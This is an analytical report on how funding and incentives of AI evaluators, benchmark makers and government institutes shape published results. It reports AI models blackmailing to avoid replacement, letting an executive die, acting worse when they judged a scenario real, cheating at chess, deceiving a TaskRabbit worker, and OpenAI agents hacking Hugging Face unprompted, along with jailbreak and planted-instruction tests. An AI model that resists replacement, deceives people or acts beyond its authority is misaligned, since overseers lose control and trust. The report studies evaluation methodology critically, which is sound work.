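# Incentives of organisations that produce AI evaluations and their effect on published results

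## Who makes AI evaluations and who pays for them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers, the companies that train models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), cite evaluations when they release a product. Customers use them to choose between products, and funders use them to decide what to fund. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them under standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Evaluations are produced by the developers themselves and by charities, start-ups, universities and governments. Each of these organisations benefits from particular results, and how much this affects what they publish is an open question.

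### Terms

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test models they did not build. One of them, the research nonprofit METR, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare many models in the same way. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, makes one called AA-Omniscience. According to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation* (2026), it has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its scoring adds credit for correct answers, deducts it for made-up ones, and does not penalise declining to answer. The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. If only correct answers counted, a model that always guessed would outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declined to answer when it didn't know.

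A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score or by users' votes. Arena's leaderboard uses votes from visitors, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Sacra, an investment-research site, put Arena's total at 82 million votes by June 2026.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI ran external red-teaming campaigns on GPT-5.5 in which testers looked for jailbreaks, or ways to get around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks.

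Developers usually report evaluation results in a system card, a document they publish with a model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, covering its own tests and some by outsiders.

### The producers and their income

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish four ways to develop an evaluation: a government builds it, a government works with a contractor, a third party builds it on a grant, or the AI company builds it. They focus on who should develop evaluations, and their scheme has no obvious place for firms that sell rankings or training data. Those firms now produce widely quoted numbers, so a description of who actually makes evaluations needs a few more categories.

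Developers' own teams do most of the testing that system cards report. An OpenAI employee who tests a model is paid by the company that wants to sell it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported for Axios that parts of today's evaluation systems, including coding benchmarks and maths tests, grew out of efforts to market new models. There is still a real case for in-house testing, because some evaluations need expertise and information that few people outside the company have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, nonetheless think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if developers submitted to outside audits. These organisations have the same sort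 of interest that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn about, though that is no reason to reject the argument.

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model) from them in what it calls significant quantities. It has also tightened its rule on gifts from individuals. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from developers' employees,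 so long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, has a more mixed income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96 per cent of the total value of donations with listed amounts. Of this, $22.7 million came in October 2026. Epoch also works for the companies whose models it measures. It developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI, evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence,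 and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising the client. Epoch also has a smaller financial interest in the industry through its savings, which include semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It holds them on the reasoning that they would pay off when its work matters most.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. It began under a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, because it saw fast-growing demand that a charity would struggle to meet (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Philanthropy still pays for its governance work and some of its research, and Apollo has reserved board seats for directors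 who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Besides running evaluations with developers, Apollo now sells Watcher, software that security teams use to monitor coding agents (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Its investors therefore have a financial interest in how worried customers are about the behaviour that Apollo measures.

Leaderboard firms need an audience and a product to sell to it. Arena sells evaluations to developers and also ranks their models. Artificial Analysis charges $417 a month per seat for its data and sells strategy advice and custom benchmarking to larger clients, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. It states that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a place on the site. As worded, the policy does not stop a ranked company from buying a subscription or a custom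 benchmark, which would give the firm a financial reason to keep that company as a customer. The firm's list of organisations that publicly refer to its work includes the model developers Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. A ranking firm becomes better known when highly ranked companies quote it.

For data vendors and consultancies, evaluation is one of several lines of business. Scale AI sells training data to developers, and Sacra's *Revenue Tied to Lab Testing Cycles* describes it as bundling evaluations with data and with infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that Accenture agreed in January 2026 to buy Faculty, a British AI company with about 400 staff that had worked closely with the government. Consultancies depend on clients' fees. Booz Allen, an American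 contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and fail to measure, for instance, how often a model writes vulnerable code. He may well be right, but his employer could also earn fees by providing the evaluations he says are missing.

Academic groups have influenced AI evaluation more than their budgets would suggest. Stanford's HELM, a framework for scoring models on many measures at once, helped to define what counts as progress. Much of this work depends on temporary research grants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which deals with evaluation in Africa, argues that project funding can produce a good single evaluation but is poorly suited to maintaining long-term capacity, which requires testing models as developers update them and building expertise over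 years. The African groups Sunbird and Lelapa did high-quality work with project funding. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but no publicly documented computing resources of its own. Grant funding probably has less effect on whether scores come out high or low than on which evaluations exist and how soon they become outdated.

Governments pay for their own institutes out of taxes. DSIT, the British science ministry, has allotted the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its share of NIST's $55 million for AI at $10 million. NIST's *Budget updates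 and discussion* (2026) gives $11.0 million, with a plan to reach $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. METR raised more than six times CAISI's yearly budget in six months, though donors may spread their commitments over several years. Tax-funded institutes don't depend on developers' payments, but they are still subject to politics. NIST justifies the planned increase partly by the aim of American "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and an agency with that aim has a reason to welcome results in which American models do better than foreign ones.

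### A map of the funding

These cases show what kinds of funding exist but not how common each is. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, provides the widest count so far. It lists the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models (the most capable ones), and traces each to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations internally. On average, a card cites about seven evaluations, of which roughly two come from outside the company.

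The same few outside evaluators appear in the model cards of different developers, and some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplies much of the money. Some overlap would occur by chance in such a small field, but the study found significantly more concentration than chance allocation would produce. METR and Epoch AI, for example, both list Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors on their funding pages, and both do contract work for the European AI Office.

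The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits undisclosed payments, and the true internal share could be higher or lower than 68 per cent. It is higher if developers ran tests that they left out of their system cards, and lower if outside groups published tests that the cards don't mention. The count also gives a week-long investigation the same weight as a quick automated run. The 68 per cent figure is best read as a description of system cards. It provides little evidence on whether internal tests produce more favourable results than external ones, because the study mapped funders and evaluators and did not measure the accuracy of scores.

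*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) states that frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. The claim about payment is too broad, since METR takes no company money and two governments fund their own testers. The claim about choice is more accurate. Even a well-funded evaluator needs access, and outside safety testing depends on developers cooperating voluntarily, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also observed.

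### Where an incentive can act

An interest can change a published result only by affecting somebody's decision. People make these decisions at five steps: choosing what to test, designing the test, running it, interpreting the outcome and publishing it.

Funders influence the choice of what to evaluate quite openly. Donations to Epoch AI include $200,000 for the pilot of a new benchmark and two grants for tracking AI models in biology. This need not be improper, since somebody has to decide what is worth measuring. But influence on this choice is hard to detect later, because a test that nobody ran leaves no score to dispute. UK AISI reports that an international network of government institutes has agreed on a partial remedy, which is that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run an evaluation.

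The designer of an evaluation decides what counts as success, how many attempts a model gets and which questions stay secret. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six model providers and 51 consumer segments to compare benchmarks whose questions and weightings were public with benchmarks that kept them private. They measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs the benchmark best matched. Keeping the questions and weightings private narrowed the gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it doesn't prove anything about real markets, but it illustrates how a defensible design decision made by the evaluator alone can make scores more or less flattering.

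Whoever runs a test needs the right version of the model, enough time and enough computing power. UK AISI could not properly test whether GPT-5.5's safeguards worked in the final configuration, so the evidence on that configuration came from OpenAI's own testing campaigns.

OpenAI and Transformer, a publication that covers AI risk, also interpreted the facts of this episode differently. OpenAI took its red-teaming as confirmation that it had fixed the problem, while Transformer concluded that nobody outside the company knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI had a launch to defend, and Transformer's focus on AI risk gives it reasons to prefer the more pessimistic interpretation.

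When developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Developers can also benefit from alarming results, which may advertise a model's power. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used "somewhat scary capability results" to their own advantage, boosting them through their choices about who gets access and what the system card features. This is a commentator's interpretation, and distinguishing promotion from candour would require knowing what the developer left out.

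Better reporting would at least show at which step someone's interests could have influenced an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template, based on 25 earlier works, that covers six kinds of information: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, the method, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how the evaluation was reviewed.

### Conflict of interest and bias

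A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to report accurately also stands to gain from a particular answer. A contract or a donor list can establish that a conflict exists. Results are biased when they differ, overall in one direction, from what a tester without the stake would have published. Showing bias requires a comparison, such as the same test run by someone else or a record of results that somebody withheld. Testers can report honestly despite a glaring conflict, or write a slanted test out of habit or ignorance even when they have no stake in the result.

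Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to developers and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is the spouse of Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. The tie is a reason to check the investigation's findings, but this exchange gives no evidence about whether they are wrong. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

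Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave its free access to models as one example. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of a pilot assessment with several developers, describes an effect on the text itself. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it stands by its conclusions. This is closer to evidence of bias than any donor list, since it shows that choices about what to publish favoured the companies. But careful authors drop weak and marginal claims about everyone, and only a reader who had seen the missing claims could tell how many were dropped through ordinary editing.

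## What testers gain by showing that a model fails

METR's omissions favoured the companies it was assessing. Other incentives push results the opposite way. Someone who shows a model failing can get press coverage, grants, customers for a remedy and attention from legislators, while someone who tests the same model and finds nothing wrong usually gets less of these. Evaluators who need a developer's cooperation have a reason to hold back, because they fear losing access. A government agency testing a foreign model, or a company testing a competitor's, doesn't have that reason.

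### Press, customers, grants and legislators

Leicht thinks press coverage rewards the wrong thing. By his estimate, a headline is almost as good when a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time as when it does so 50 per cent of the time, though reporters may distinguish a model that "could" misbehave from one that "will". If so, a tester gains a great deal from finding the first example of a bad behaviour and very little from the tedious work of measuring how common it is. Leicht offers this as an observer's impression and gives no count of headlines.

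Security vendors can turn press coverage of their tests into sales. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, and Graphistry, which sells tools for security investigations, both tested it. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, the results supported only the claim that the model could compete on specific detection and investigation tasks. They did not show that it equalled Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricts to vetted partners, at writing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* nonetheless said that GLM-5.2 had "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding", though the article limited this to targeted tasks. Semgrep benefits from the broader claim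 because a company that expects attackers to have a free bug-finding model has more reason to buy a scanner. Neither article gives any sign that Semgrep tilted its test, and the exaggeration seems to have come from the reporting.

The conflict is sharper when a tester also helps to write the rules. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and campaigns for regulation. Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. A law that required more testing would have enlarged the market for firms like Gray Swan. Hendrycks's double role eventually ended, but Leicht thinks the safety side had arguably already lost a lot of political support because of it. Leicht doesn't accuse anybody of publishing a slanted result.

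The link between alarming results and grants is harder to document. Leicht observes that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with the policy groups that want evaluations written into law. This shows a common interest, but not that a funder ever rewarded a bad result or dropped a grantee after a good one. Primatology offers a clearer case of findings affecting funding. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts how funders withdrew from the whole line of research after the psychologist Herb Terrace published negative results on whether apes can learn language. Researchers in a small field can reasonably fear that a thorough null result will end funding for all of them.

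Influence on policy is easier to trace, because politicians cite their evidence. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the chairmen cite two tests of a Zhipu model. An unnamed American developer had reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. NIST had found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. One group of the report's recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". The developer competes with Zhipu, so it could profit if Congress followed this advice. NIST's finding supports part of the developer's claim, but ranking first among open-weight models doesn't establish that the model was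 as good as Mythos Preview.

Politicians can also give testers' results a meaning they didn't have in the original evaluation. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and describes work on DeepSeek's models as helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The evaluation's key findings concern the model's capability and price, not its safety.

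### A government that tests its rival's models

The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, so the choice of what to test was political rather than the testers' own. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a task. In CAISI's announcement of the results, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

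The testers' hopes for a particular result would not be enough to explain the gap between 8 and 94 per cent. Some of the other findings depend more on what CAISI chose to measure. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but it looked only for Chinese narratives, and Chinese models were always likely to do worst on those. It also reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, which does not show how the other three American models compared.

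In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford objects to the framing and points out that the CAISI report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. He labels his conclusions about CAISI's motives as opinion. His point weakens Lutnick's rhetoric more than the measurements, because a model without backdoors can still be very easy to jailbreak.

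CAISI's later work has better protection against motivated choices. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected for its own report, the model looked level with American models only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. The gap was large on some tests and absent on others:

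| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, CAISI's own) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, CAISI's own, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI built two of the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst, but the gap is about as wide on the third, which the non-government ARC Prize Foundation built. It therefore seems more likely that DeepSeek had picked benchmarks that favoured its model, or that the model had been trained on material from the public ones, than that CAISI's tests were biased against it. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding its political masters can't have wanted. Similarly,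 when it assessed GLM-5.2, CAISI agreed that the model was probably the strongest open-weight one for coding but rejected the claim that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.7.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. K3 never achieved full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The institutes also reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure capability, and they published no matching test with those safeguards on. Readers therefore learn that the Chinese model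 is weaker and poorly guarded, but not how much better guarded its rivals are. A government competing with China can cite the first finding as a reason not to buy the model and the second as a reason to restrict it.

The choice of subject and Lutnick's commentary show a clear political interest, but the evaluations give little sign that this interest changed the scores.

### Danger as an advertisement

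Leicht's point that developers can profit from alarming results about their own models fits several releases. Anthropic considered Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so powerful that it placed a model on the third level of its four-level risk scale for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Customers can easily take such a rating as a recommendation.

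Mythos Preview is a stronger example. Anthropic researchers call its ability to write exploits "a step-change over previous frontier models" and say this was one of the main reasons Anthropic released it through Project Glasswing, a restricted programme, instead of putting it on general sale (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). In August 2026, Z.ai similarly limited access to GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, to selected security partners. It also published the model's score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, which was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

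The same announcement can be a sincere warning and good publicity. A developer that restricts a model loses sales, at least at first, which is some evidence that the warning is sincere. The Kimi K3 assessment also broadly supports the warning, because it found a wide gap between the best American models and the best open ones at writing exploits. But the publicity has lasted. To convey how dangerous the Zhipu model was, the House chairmen compared it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, "deemed too dangerous for general release", using Anthropic's decision about its own product as a standard for judging a competitor's.

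### How a search inflates alarm

Testers who want to find a failure usually try many scenarios. Suppose that a bad behaviour appears in 2 per cent of the scenarios that a tester might write. Each new scenario then has a 98 per cent chance of showing nothing. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that all *n* of them show nothing is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of finding the behaviour at least once is

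1 − 0.98^*n*.

This comes to about 64 per cent for 50 scenarios and about 98 per cent for 200. The behaviour is equally common in both cases, but the tester has tried more scenarios in the second. Real searches are usually more efficient, because a tester who gets a near miss will adjust that scenario instead of starting afresh.

Searching for a wording that makes a model fail can also inflate the rate that the tester reports. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs whatever the wording, and a tester tries 50 wordings with ten runs each. The chance that at least one wording will show the behaviour in four or more of its ten runs is 47 per cent. A tester who published only that wording would report a rate of 40 per cent or higher, although the true rate is 10 per cent. The tester can correct this by running the chosen wording again on fresh samples and publishing the second result.

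Even when measured on fresh samples, a high failure rate within one scenario doesn't show how often that scenario comes up, and the frequency of a behaviour in ordinary use depends on both. If a model misbehaves 96 per cent of the time in a situation that makes up one in a million of its tasks, the result is about one incident per million tasks. A search for failures measures the 96 per cent but not the one in a million. It can therefore support the claim "this can happen", and even "this happens reliably under these conditions". To support "this happens often", a tester needs situations chosen without regard to the result, preferably from records of real use.

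### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's 2025 work on blackmail illustrates all of these points. The system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers also instructed it to "consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals". PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* reported that the model resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs.

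A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). In a more extreme scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

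*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes posts in which Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, says they arrived at the scenario by "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". The team kept adding details: the chief executive was out of reach, employees had already tried and failed to change the decision, and the replacement had an imminent deadline. Each detail mattered, Lynch wrote, "to funnel models toward seeing harmful actions as their only option".

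A search like that could produce a fluke, but the prompts the researchers had tuned on Claude also produced blackmail in other companies' models without any changes. Those models served as a fresh sample. thezvi rightly puts a lot of weight on this result, which makes it very unlikely that the rates came from lucky wording. It doesn't show that the situation is common, because all the models faced the same one.

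The researchers were careful in some of their claims and not in others. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". But they also wrote that the consistency across models was a sign of "a more fundamental risk", and that the models had "calculated" harm "as the optimal path". Journalists could quote either the caveats or the dramatic claims.

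Nolan's article for Fortune put the 96 per cent figure in its headline and the forced choice in the body. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that a model has the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, complained that the coverage as a whole presented "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post defending the study, also exaggerated the results by putting every model above 80 per cent, although DeepSeek-R1 was at 79 and two others were at exactly 80.

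A critic who writes as nostalgebraist, and who had called the research "deeply, offensively unserious", later rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic. To his surprise, Claude Opus 4 still very often acted strategically to preserve itself, which he found more alarming than the original result. But this behaviour seemed to depend heavily on a line in the instructions about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that blackmail persisted in the original scenario without that line. Both could be right, since they were using different scenarios.

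Critics and defenders also interpret another of Lynch's comparisons differently. When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. Lynch thought that models seem to behave worse when they conclude that a scenario is real. He may be right, but because the researchers didn't assign the belief, something else about a run could have influenced both what the model concluded and what it did. If the rest of the set-up was unchanged, just asking the question brought the rate well below 96 per cent, which shows how much the figure depends on details.

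### "Lessons from a Chimp"

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, think that research on scheming is repeating the mistakes of the ape-language experiments of the 1960s and 1970s. In those experiments, researchers raised chimpanzees almost as their own children and taught them signs. They collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimp Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, recorded every interaction between his chimp Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

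The paper makes four criticisms of the AI work:

- Researchers rely on anecdotes.
- Studies often lack a hypothesis and a control condition.
- There is no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- The conclusions use words like "pretending" and "willing" that the evidence doesn't justify.

The GPT-4 system card described the model deceiving a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. People who retell the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study of models that cheat at chess as an example of poor controls. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which they accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves.

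The UK AISI paper also describes a motive that has little to do with money. It argues that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about powerful AI, and that this makes them over-interpret results that confirm their worry. Many of the papers come from a small, close community with overlapping authors. Disclosing funding would not address this kind of bias. UK AISI belongs to the community that tests for dangerous behaviour, so its staff gain little by disparaging the field, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible.

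The blackmail study withstands these criticisms better than most. It reports rates over many runs and many models rather than anecdotes. It also includes some of the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues want, because the researchers separated the threat of replacement from the conflict of goals and found that each was enough by itself to cause harmful behaviour. The criticism about theory applies more strongly. The scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, and Summerfield and colleagues argue that nobody can then tell a hidden motive from a model playing the part it was given. They compare this to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. They would test the model by giving it the same conflict of instructions with a harmless cover story, such as which of two desserts to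 recommend. If the model wavers just as much, then much of the alarm came from the blackmail story rather than the model's behaviour.

The criticism of language also applies, because saying that the models "calculated" their path assumes that their written reasoning is a faithful record of what produced the output. Researchers disagree about whether it is.

### The case for looking for failures

Defenders of the blackmail study reply that finding failures is the tester's job. Anthropic had trained its models not to behave this way in any setting, so a single scenario in which they do shows that the training did not fully work. thezvi adds that misbehaviour in an obviously artificial test may be more worrying than misbehaviour in a realistic one, because the model had every chance to notice that it was being tested and behave well. *Contrived evaluations* argues more modestly that researchers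 need to map which conditions bring out which behaviour, which they can't do without trying strange conditions.

This is a good defence of the experiments, and Summerfield and colleagues accept some of it. They agree that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, and that it is sometimes right to publish early because models improve every few months. But they argue that high stakes don't justify a lower standard of proof, because treating weak evidence as strong would lose the field credibility that it will need later. The disagreement is mostly about what people can claim once they have found a failure. One reproducible failure is enough for someone who wants to repair a model's training, but someone deciding whether to let the model read company email needs to know how likely the failure is.

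An incident in July 2026 supports the claim that AI agents can do serious unauthorised things outside a contrived test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face on their own, and that Hugging Face needed real effort and the help of open-weight models to fend them off. No tester had written a story to make attacking an outside company look like the only option. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) treated the models' actions as the most important news of that week, ahead of the dispute between Washington and Beijing over whose models to use. The incident doesn't confirm the 96 per cent figure or show that blackmail in particular is likely, and neither a single incident nor a single scenario can establish a rate.

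### Whether null results get published

A reader can correct for a tester's search only if the tester reports how extensive it was. Nobody seems to have counted how many attempts to make models misbehave fail and go unpublished. Lynch's "hundreds of prompts" suggests that even a single project can produce many scenarios in which the model doesn't misbehave. A list of these scenarios, though not a random sample of real situations, would show how much pressure a model needs before it misbehaves. *Contrived evaluations* proposes measuring this directly, by timing how long people take to make a model misbehave.

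Summerfield and colleagues found that much of the scheming research appears in blog posts and social media threads, and that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies they reviewed had been formally peer reviewed. A null result would be just as easy to post, but it would bring the tester less attention, and Terrace's example suggests that it could bring the field less money.

Testers do publish some null results, usually when those results serve another purpose. Anthropic announced that a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never attempted blackmail on the same evaluation (Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The company could now take credit for fixing a problem that it had first gained attention by finding.

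*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tests a prompting method meant to improve models' ethical reasoning. It recreates the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios to see whether the method reduces harmful actions. The plan, registered before any tests were run, set out what to report if no model misbehaved in the first place. Every model clearly refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario the models refused or hedged, and many of the hedges looked like refusals cut off by the length limit. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Developers may have eliminated the behaviour generally or only in scenarios that resemble the published ones, and results from a widely known scenario can't show which.

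## Why benchmarks saturate and get replaced

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. The models may have mastered the skill being tested, or only the benchmark itself. Either way, somebody then builds a harder one. Authors, developers and vendors can all benefit from a new benchmark, which is a reason to check whether the old one really needed replacing.

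### Four causes

A benchmark can saturate because models have made real progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) treats saturation as good news when the benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill, because models have then mastered that skill. They should also do well on new questions and on tests that other people have built differently.

Developers can also train for a benchmark without using its questions. If a coding benchmark consists of bug reports from Python projects, a developer can collect thousands of other Python bugs and train on those. The model will then do well on new bug reports too, but may improve much less at designing a program from scratch. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. In the simulated market that Dave and colleagues built, model providers couldn't see how much weight each benchmark gave to skills such as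 reasoning and safety, but they gradually inferred the weights by comparing their expected and actual scores. Scores diverged from user satisfaction when the weights differed from users' needs and providers learned that investing for the benchmark raised scores faster than investing for users. The researchers acknowledge that this outcome partly follows from how they set up the simulation.

Targeted training is hard to separate from real progress. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where models worked without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Heavy training on programming does make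 a model better at programming, but its coding scores are weak evidence of how well it would do legal work.

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. This can easily occur by accident, because developers train on vast amounts of public text and people post benchmarks online. A contaminated model should do worse on equally hard new questions than on the old ones. Testers can check that the two sets are equally hard by giving both to people, or to models whose training ended before the original benchmark came out. Testers can also look for contamination by trying to get the model to recite a question or its answer. Recitation shows that the model has seen the material, but not how much this raised its score.

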